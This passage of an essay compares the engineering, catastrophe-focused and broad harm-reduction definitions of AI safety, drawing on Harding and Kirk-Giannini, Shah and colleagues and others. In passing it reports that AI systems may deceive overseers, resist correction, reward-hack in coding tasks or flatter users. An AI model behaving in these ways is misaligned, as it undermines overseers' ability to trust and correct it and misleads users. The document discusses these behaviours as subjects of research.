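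Extinction also fits the older definition better than their account suggests, because a machine that killed everyone would damage human health. Engineers would recognize the harm, but they have no accident record from which to estimate its probability. If people survived but permanently lost control, that would be a new kind of harm, as is discrimination that causes no physical injury.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they see a benefit in risk assessments that cover more kinds of harm, because these can reveal how risks interact and where reducing one makes another worse. A wider range of possible harms also forces developers writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) to state which ones they have addressed.

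The problems they describe are quarrels within the field and a loss of meaning. After governments issued a declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that they had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and "threats to life and limb" to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and look after people who had lost their jobs.

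Albergotti's comparison is a better argument for dividing the work than for neglecting bias, since the United States has another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for discrimination at work. Tasioulas's complaint is harder to answer, because an engineer cannot test a system against every human value at once. Vague definitions also make it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and policymakers say which meaning of safety they are using.

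### Limits on harm and limits on method

The engineering definition limits which harms count, but not how researchers study them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize a different claim, which they call the Engineering Conception. On this view, research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analyzing and managing risks. The names are easy to confuse, but research can be classified differently under the two claims, as these examples illustrate.

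| Research | Concerns health, property or the environment | Uses safety engineering's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of a self-driving car | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard analysis of a hiring program that discriminates | No | Yes |
| Philosophical argument that a very capable AI system would have reasons to kill people | Yes | No |
| Philosophical account of what makes a hiring program unfair | No | No |

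Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the Engineering Conception excludes work that many consider central to AI safety. One example is the theory of instrumental convergence, according to which systems with very different final goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and power. Other examples are philosophical work on what alignment should mean, attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. They argue that none of this work recognizably uses engineering methods.

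They also expect practical harm if institutions adopt this view. Funders would neglect useful theoretical work, and politicians would not consult the people who do it. A company could follow every engineering procedure and say it is committed to safety while ignoring research on autonomous AI agents, for which they find no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

The objection is stronger for theory than for governance. Safety engineering has long depended on rules and institutions. Regulators use standards such as IEC 61508 to judge good practice, and a licence for a large AI model would be a familiar kind of safeguard. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also resembles ordinary risk analysis, although the evidence is much thinner. But engineers need a system, or at least a design, to examine, and a theoretical argument about what almost any highly capable agent would want doesn't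 give them one.

It is also unclear how many people hold the strict view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, suggests it. The passage they quote describes an approach "inspired by" system safety that could coordinate the work of the ethics and safety communities. One can accept that without denying that philosophers do AI safety research. Fearnley and Habli read the same paper more strongly, as arguing that AI safety research should be brought entirely within safety science.

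### Social harm as a safety problem

Weidinger and colleagues are among the researchers who think safety engineering can address social harm. Roel Dobbe argues for this view in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). System safety is a branch of safety engineering that treats accidents as products of a whole system, including its operators and the organizations that run it. Dobbe argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone, and must also analyze where people will use the system, whom it affects and which institutions are responsible for it.

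In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe revisit the 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues using real incidents instead of an imaginary cleaning robot. They conclude that the agenda's vocabulary describes some of what goes wrong, but that researchers also need a sociotechnical account to understand why systems and their safeguards fail in practice.

Weidinger and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems at three levels. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, an evaluator would first test how often the model produces false statements. At the second level, human interaction, the evaluator would study whether people believe the statements and act on them. At the third, the evaluator would look for effects on society, such as a general loss of trust in medical information. Testing the model alone would cover only the first level.

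In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond classify such harms by whether they affect individuals, groups or society. Their scheme is based on a 2023 workshop that included safety engineers from other fields, AI researchers and lawyers. A car crash and an automated system that fires someone by mistake are both individual harms, usually caused by errors in development. A hiring program that learns to discriminate against women harms a group, usually because of biased data, so its developers may have to correct the data or collect more. To compare harms, they suggest combining severity with the number of people a system reaches. A social media feed that makes one user unhappy does little damage, but the same effect on millions could be very serious.

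Even safety engineers disagree about which harms AI safety should cover. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific". He would include bias, misinformation and threats to democracy, while keeping the specialist methods that engineers developed to control physical and psychological harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* also includes unintended harm to institutions in its definition, and calls a medical AI system with embedded biases unsafe.

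The sociotechnical researchers make a good case that safety engineering's methods can work on social harm, but they don't answer Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that theoretical research has no system to analyze. Their approach also removes the limit on what counts as harm, which separates the engineering definition from the broad one. If discrimination and damage to democracy count as harm, the main thing left of the engineering definition is its test of acceptable risk.

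### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose the software a government uses to check disability benefit claims misreads a man's income record and stops payments he is entitled to. He loses money, but the error does not injure him or damage his property. Under the guide's definition of harm, stopping the payments is probably not in itself a safety failure.

The mistake would count as a safety failure if he could no longer afford heating or medicine and fell ill. It would then have damaged his health, though less directly than the accidents that safety engineers usually study. Severe psychological trauma would count too, but ordinary worry would not. If a second man had the same faulty record but enough savings to avoid such harm, the definition would not treat the mistake as a safety failure in his case. If the program made most of its mistakes about one ethnic group, this would not by itself count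 as harm either.

The methods of safety engineering apply much more easily. The hazard is a program that can misread income records, and the hazardous event is a wrongful refusal. Officials could estimate how often wrongful refusals happen by comparing a sample of decisions with the correct ones, and ask claimants how badly they suffered. They could then reduce the risk in the order that the 1999 guide recommends. The best remedy would be a design in which the program can approve claims but never stop a payment. The next would be for an official to check each case before any payment stops, and the last would be a letter explaining how to appeal.

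Judging the remaining risk is harder. Engineers accept a small number of failures if the benefits are large enough and further protection would cost too much. But the man has a legal right to his money however low the error rate is, and he could reasonably say that the office owes him a correction.

Einarsson and colleagues would probably count the refusal as harm to an individual, like a mistaken dismissal, and a pattern of refusals against one ethnic group as harm to a group. With NIST's list, one can criticize the program without calling it unsafe. Misreading the record is a failure of validity and reliability. If the man cannot find out what went wrong or get it corrected, the office has also failed on accountability and transparency, even if he never falls ill.

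## The narrow definition, which limits the field to catastrophe

The narrow definition limits AI safety research to preventing catastrophe from highly capable AI, so it leaves out the man whose disability payments stopped, even if he fell ill as a result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a strict version, in which the field is exclusively about catastrophe, and a looser one, in which it is primarily about catastrophe. Research on a faulty benefits program is outside the field on the strict version and at best marginal on the looser one.

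### Who uses it

Many organizations in the field describe their work this way. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that the company's Alignment Science team works to reduce the risk of catastrophes "such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control". METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models, wants to provide evidence that helps the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes". MATS, a training programme for new researchers, said in 2026 that it was working to reduce risks from unaligned AI. Government funding can have a similar limit. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites projects on misaligned systems whose actions could threaten "our collective security". The charitable funder EA Funds is closer to the loose version, since its new fund for transformative AI prioritizes global catastrophic risks but is open to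 other work.

An organization can specialize in catastrophe without claiming that nothing else is AI safety. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's research agenda and limit it to severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They add that other risks are also important. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that what matters is how researchers apply the term, not how they would define it. A researcher may agree, for example, that AI safety is about harm from AI and still treat bias as outside the field.

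People who use the narrow definition also disagree about how bad a catastrophe has to be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and suggests keeping "existential" for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a much lower threshold from research on safety cases, "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Extinction would kill about a million times as many people, so an argument that holds for extinction may not hold for every catastrophe above the lower threshold.

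### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti in 2024 that people need one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He said these are different risks, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in the same article that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

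The problems certainly call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues sort risks from AI into four areas by the kind of remedy they need:

- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the system to do harm, for example to attack a power grid. Developers can restrict access to dangerous capabilities and watch for attempts to reach them.
- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. Developers can improve its training, and can also treat it as computer-security staff treat an employee they don't trust.
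- **Mistakes.** The system does harm without realizing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that it didn't know needed maintenance. Ordinary testing and gradual deployment help here.
- **Structural risks.** The harm comes from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, so changing one of them would not have prevented it. The remedy is often a new norm or institution.

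But these differences don't match the division between catastrophe and lesser harm. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas apply to harm from AI in general. Using a chatbot to cheat one pensioner is misuse, and so is using it to attack a power grid. A mistake can also be catastrophic, although Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

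Even if the two projects need separate names, it doesn't follow that the one about extinction should keep "AI safety". Aguirre's advice would be just as easy to follow if "AI safety" meant the whole subject and each part had its own name, such as Critch and Krueger's "existential safety".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. They point out that most technical research in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it is useful against harms of every size. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on making a chatbot harder to trick, and only one of them connects the result to more powerful future systems. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done AI safety research. The researchers who make the connection will mostly be those who already accept the definition, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini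 call this gatekeeping. This is a good objection to the strict version of the definition, but catastrophe could still be a specialty, since an experiment can be useful to two fields.

Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias, many of whom, in his experience, scorned the idea of extinction risk, were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. He offered Albergotti no evidence for this, and the earlier history suggests a simpler explanation. Amodei and colleagues had already used "AI safety" for everyday accidents in 2016 because they wanted other machine-learning researchers to take the subject seriously.

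### Keeping safety out of party politics

There is also a tactical argument for separate names. A White House advisory committee discussed the scope of AI safety in March 2024. One attendee told Albergotti of a worry that the wider definition groups inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought it absurd to use one term both for the survival of civilization and for how many women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. Albergotti concluded that grouping the subjects would expose all of them to "toxic political discourse" and make each less likely to succeed.

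Later events partly support Albergotti. Because NIST lists safety and fairness separately, the White House's 2025 instructions on diversity had little effect on safety, but the separation did not protect fairness. His proposal would shield research on catastrophe and leave research on bias unprotected, so it would poorly serve anyone who cares about both.

It is also doubtful that present harms are more partisan than catastrophe. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the American government's broad approach covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties. Measures against catastrophe also meet political opposition. Swoboda and colleagues recount that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

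*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* suggests that researchers who stay out of the quarrel between safety and ethics may protect their funding from political polarization. But staying out also leaves each side with its caricature of the other, which can deepen the division and make it harder to agree on policy. The paper presents both effects as possibilities and doesn't measure either.

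### Scale, neglect and irreversibility

Most people who prefer the narrow definition do so mainly because of the size of the danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the figure would still be 400,000. This is why hearing only that extinction is unlikely does little to change the minds of people who worry about it.

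Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that scale matters but deny that it should settle the definition. If preventing catastrophe is the best way to reduce harm, it will still come first under their definition, which covers every harm, but its priority will no longer be automatic. They suspect that it would not come first in a fair comparison, but they give no estimate to support this, and the arithmetic above suggests that they need one.

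Supporters add that few people work on the problem, and Center for AI Safety's *About us* calls AI safety "highly neglected". That claim is harder to accept now than it was a few years ago. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected to give away around $1 billion in 2026 for AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophes, and said it was shorter of staff than of money. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of those accepted at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Work on highly capable AI is therefore no longer obviously neglected compared with fairness research. It still looks small compared with the AI industry, where investment in generative AI alone had reached $25.2 billion in 2023, according to an estimate that Swoboda and colleagues cite.

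Irreversibility is a better reason for treating catastrophe separately, because it changes how researchers have to work. Engineers can usually learn from failures, as Waymo's could when their first remedy for the school-bus problem didn't work, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Shah and colleagues give this as their reason for limiting their agenda to severe harm, which researchers "cannot wait to observe" before deciding what to do. They call this an evidence dilemma, since the work has to start before there is clear evidence that AI systems have the dangerous capabilities.

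Shah and colleagues assume that AI systems will not become much more capable in one sudden jump, provided that the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. If so, researchers can test a safeguard on today's models, find where it fails and improve it before stronger models arrive. This makes the work more like ordinary engineering than one might expect from the word "catastrophe". Shah and colleagues also leave the most speculative dangers, such as new kinds of risk from superintelligence, to later research.

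The argument from irreversibility doesn't cover everything that the narrow definition includes. After a disaster that killed several thousand people, the survivors could still investigate it and change the rules, as they do after an earthquake or a chemical leak. Only extinction, permanent loss of control and perhaps a few other outcomes would prevent that. The argument therefore supports a threshold much higher than thousands of deaths.

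### What companies will fix anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to deal with some present harms. When users of Gemini's image generator complained about biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues use this case to show that companies talk about more than future risks. The case also supports an argument for the narrow definition. A company loses customers within days over an embarrassing picture, but it earns very little from a safeguard against a catastrophe that never happens. Charities and governments might therefore do more good by paying for the safeguard.

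This works only for failures that customers or journalists can see. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model is not a customer of the company that built the model, and may never learn that applicants of another race did better. It took outside researchers to reveal the racial gaps in face analysis and health care. Companies may also prefer to keep problems quiet. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's staff agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks.

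Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the narrow definition to make safetywashing worse, because a developer could talk about safety from distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of its current products. But vague, broad definitions invite safetywashing too, so a company could probably gain a reputation for safety without doing the work under either kind of definition.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

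Somebody has to choose the threshold for catastrophe, even though it looks neutral. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, racism against Black people has been catastrophic for centuries, and researchers who call it a side issue have accepted the judgement of the people who suffer least from it.

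Silva and Oduro's count of papers appears to support this, though their method produces part of the result. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mention race and none makes it central. But they assigned each paper to one main class, and their definition of AI ethics already included research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would have been classed as ethics. The rarity of even passing mentions in the remaining papers is more telling, because methods for making models safe can themselves affect some groups worse than others.

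The objection has little force against a threshold of extinction, which would kill everyone, but it has more against the lower threshold. Far fewer homes have to be ruined in a rich city than in a poor one to cause billions of dollars in damage, so a threshold in dollars gives more weight to the losses of the rich. A threshold in deaths avoids this but tends to favour sudden events over slow ones. If a medical algorithm shortened thousands of lives over 20 years by referring too few Black patients, it would do as much harm as a disaster that made the news around the world. To be consistent, supporters of the narrow definition would have to count that as a catastrophe or explain why the deaths must come all at once or from a more capable system.

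*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives another example of what a threshold leaves out. A chatbot trained to please its users may flatter them, and this sycophancy could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. The cause is misalignment, the central subject of the narrow field, but some definitions of catastrophic harm exclude these effects to focus on specific hazards.

### Contested forecasts

The narrow definition also ties a field of research to predictions that many people reject. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges two publications from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says both assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He also says both depend on a chain of claims that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014: an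 AI system improves itself faster and faster, it becomes far more intelligent than people, and its goals turn out to be lethally different from theirs.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail. A system's goal will probably be slightly wrong, and almost any goal gives the system a reason to resist correction. If the system has become much more capable than people, its resistance will succeed. Each step is open to dispute. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

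A chain of uncertain claims is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each of four steps had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 6%. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of the outcome, but not to ignore the danger. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a shorter route to catastrophe that needs no superintelligence, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risks that some of them must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason for more caution, since nobody knows which ones are wrong.

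Part of the dispute is about how far away the danger is, and that has changed quickly. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it didn't think AI systems posed catastrophic risks, mainly because they lacked many of the necessary capabilities, such as doing novel research or manipulating large numbers of people. That reason no longer applies once systems gain those capabilities. In October of the same year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had already released, and rated the risk that these models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

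Research from 2026 on coding agents shows a similar change in a less alarming form. Amodei and colleagues had to illustrate reward hacking with an imaginary robot, but ten years later *Coding or Cheating?* documented it in leading models. Nobody would call that a catastrophe, but researchers can now study one of the failures behind the forecasts in products that people use every day. Harding and Kirk-Giannini described the narrow field as concerned with catastrophic harm from future systems. As those systems come into use, the narrow definition has to rely more on the severity of the harm to separate the field from other research on AI.

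### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In June 2023 *Nature* told readers in an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is the best-known objection to focusing on catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, had called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

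Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from the press. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. This, the argument goes, draws effort away from present harms. They doubt nearly every step. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates, and in the tobacco and energy industries they usually played down risks. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems at about the time he vetoed the one on catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs, but consider the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life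 Institute, which has long focused on existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the argument with three online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated various outcomes. In the last experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

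The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, and mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
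|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The fall did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a large fall but not one of up to 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

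*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in treating this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured people's answers after they read five headlines once, not what years of news coverage might do. Participants could also rate one danger higher without rating another lower, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi's results on distraction don't cover grants, laws or the research that universities hire people to do, which many critics had in mind. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

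Other research suggests that warnings of extinction may be too weak to draw much public attention away from other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. It reports that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. People who mainly fear catastrophe therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

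The situation is different for institutions that can cover only so much. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from their 2026 report to concentrate on frontier risks. How much the omission matters depends on whether governments also read the other assessments the report refers them to.

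## The broad definition, which counts all work against harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who defend the broad definition at greatest length, hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition sets no minimum size of harm and prescribes no method. It therefore includes research on the program that stopped a man's disability payments, whether or not he fell ill, and research on a machine that might resist being switched off. Because it counts harms from development, it also covers work on the energy used in training and on the treatment of the people who prepare the data.

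### What the definition includes and leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort this research into three kinds. The first involves no experiments and includes lists of the harms AI might cause and philosophical arguments about whether capable systems would seek power. The second examines how existing systems behave, for instance by testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The third is work to make systems less harmful by removing dangerous material from training data, screening a model's inputs and outputs, or auditing systems throughout their development and use.

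Many researchers say they accept something like this definition, but people don't always apply the concept they profess. Philosophers distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people think they are using, from the "operative" concept, which actually guides their use of a word. When Harding and Kirk-Giannini read it, Wikipedia's article on AI safety described a field concerned with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. A milder case is a survey of approaches to safety by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), published in *Artificial Intelligence*. It defines the field as mitigating the harms caused by AI systems, but the approaches in its abstract are instilling human values in AI, supervising systems more capable than people, understanding how models work, and making sure that powerful systems accept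 being shut down. A reader would hardly guess from this list that research on privacy or biased hiring belongs to the same field.

A definition this wide might seem to cover every moral question about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a lot of research on such questions has some other purpose than reducing harm:

- **Legitimacy.** A program might decide benefit claims more accurately than officials do, and people could still ask what gives the government the right to use it.
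- **Justice for people already harmed.** Work on accountability is mainly about what companies and governments owe their victims. Research on preventing wrongful refusals of benefits is AI safety, but research on how to compensate the man whose payments stopped is not.
- **Transparency for its own sake.** People may deserve an explanation of an important decision even if it does nothing to prevent the next bad one.
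- **Human flourishing.** Some researchers want to use AI to do good, for example by creating new forms of political representation.

A project can have several purposes and so belong to several fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that safety researchers usually assume that some outcome is harmful and that they can measure how often it happens. Research that questions these assumptions is often outside the field. Some fairness research questions them because the researchers doubt that anyone can measure fairness. The broad definition therefore includes much fairness research, but not all of it.

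### The argument for adopting it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are recommending a concept of AI safety, not claiming that everyone already uses it. Their method, conceptual engineering, is to work out what a concept is for and then look for the version that would best serve that purpose. Feminist philosophers have used it to propose accounts of gender that would help free people from oppression. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research people already regard as central to the field, and should help reduce the harm AI causes. They accept that a word does not hurt anyone directly, but it can influence which projects receive money and which experts politicians consult.

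AI safety research includes both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would want power and software that detects unusual inputs to a model. They share no methods and concern different systems, but both aim to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that limiting the field to catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude many experiments on present models, and that limiting it to engineering would exclude the philosophy. They see nothing that would unify the field under a definition wider than harm reduction.

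Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers gives some support to the first of these points. Of the 2,182 safety papers they counted, 72% dealt mainly with interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). All three can help against harms of many sizes. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or ways to control a system that its developers don't trust. But a paper's topic doesn't settle why its authors wrote it. A researcher may study the inside of a neural network because she fears human extinction, and the narrow definition would then include her work.

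To test the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second works the same way but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the third, every kind of harm matters, but researchers must use engineering methods and politicians consult only engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two reject some useful projects and experts before comparing them with the rest.

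One worry is that the first community would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that researchers with a wider knowledge of society might have new ideas about catastrophic risks too. Their main reply is that research on catastrophe would still take priority if it deserved to. This holds for their imagined community, which they assume ranks projects correctly. In a real community, reviewers might undervalue research on a disaster that has never happened, because there are no victims to interview and no accident records to cite.

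Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations are more concrete. The same conferences and journals should publish research on social and catastrophic harms, and researchers should start new ones if the existing ones can't. People who study toxic language should follow developments in mechanistic interpretability, and people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. Funders should be open to projects that don't promise to reduce catastrophic risk. AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They expect many readers to find all this obviously sensible. Most of it is, and someone who prefers a narrower definition could accept most of it, but merging the teams is a much larger step.

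### Whether an aim can define a field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize the narrow definition for treating two identical experiments differently when only one paper mentions future systems. Their own definition has a similar problem. Suppose two teams discover the same way to make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. One team wants to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice, and the other wants to sell more subscriptions. Under the broad definition, only the first team has done AI safety research, even if their methods and results are identical.

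Aims seem to be a poor guide for sorting papers, because reviewers would often have to guess them. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety researchers may still have been interested in preventing harm, since abstracts are short and they may have left out an aim that their colleagues would assume.

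The problem is less serious for the broad definition than for the narrow one, because researchers can say they want to prevent harm without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. The requirement therefore excludes fewer people, but it may exclude too few. A more accurate model usually makes fewer harmful mistakes, so the requirement does little to prevent safetywashing.

If the definition instead counted research that actually reduces harm, whatever its aim, nobody could classify a project until someone had tried out the results. It would also exclude a careful experiment on a safeguard that turned out not to work, whereas trials of drugs that fail are still medical research. Aim is probably the best criterion available for a field that exists to solve a problem, as long as people don't expect a sharp boundary.

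The word "harm" also makes the broad definition hard to apply. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper on harms from forecasting, points out that harm is hard to define without assuming answers to disputed questions about rights, duties and justice. It provisionally defines harm as unjustly or wrongly setting back the interests of a person or group. A translator who loses most of her work to a cheap AI service has suffered a setback, but people disagree about whether anyone has wronged her. If a setback must be unjust or wrongful to count as harm, they have to settle that disagreement before they can say whether research on her situation is AI safety. If any setback counts, the field has to include research on the ordinary effects of competition. If safety researchers take it for granted which outcomes are harmful, people in another field may be better placed to settle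 the question.

### Whether a broad field would choose better projects

The comparison of the three communities is partly circular. Someone who chooses from a full list of projects can't do worse than someone who chooses from part of it, if both judge the projects correctly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, but it is uncertain whether a broad field would manage to do this. A panel comparing a study of biased hiring with a safeguard against engineered viruses will partly be guessing, and its members may well favour the subject they know. Specialists who compare similar proposals have an easier task.

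The comparison also ignores everyone outside AI safety. If the field dealt only with catastrophe, fairness researchers could still study hiring programs with their own journals and funders. The comparison should therefore count the harm that all the fields prevent together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the fields don't have equal access to power, since a minister who asks for "AI safety" experts may meet people from only one of them. This is their best argument on the point, although the minister could invite experts from both.

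Separate fields can already work together to some extent. A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a talk there in which Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment. Anthropic trains its models with a written list of principles, which a model uses to rank possible answers. Its own researchers had written the earlier lists, but for this experiment about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed new ones, and the researchers kept those with enough support. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's list showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Public participation, which Silva and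 Oduro class under ethics, had made a safety technique slightly fairer.

Researchers have also planned joint work. Kirk-Giannini and researchers who work mainly on catastrophic risk helped write *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). The agenda acknowledges that different priorities and preferred solutions have led to conflict between the groups, but it finds "significant overlap" in the results they want from AI and proposes research in that overlap.

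Cooperation may not require an agreed definition. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that several communities can use together while each understands it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, applied the language of safety to civil rights, job disruption and the prevention of biological attacks. On this view, a single official definition could do some damage by leaving people less room to contest what safety means. Separate fields can do useful joint work without merging, though nobody has measured whether they prevent as much harm when in good contact as a merged field would.

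A broad definition might also have political drawbacks. *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post by a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association between AI safety and "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. The writer is unsure how well this has worked, and thinks that bias need not divide the parties, since later studies found that language models are biased against conservatives. If the tactic does work, the broad definition could make some harms harder to prevent, which would count against it by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own method, since they chose it to reduce harm.

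### How small harms are connected to catastrophe

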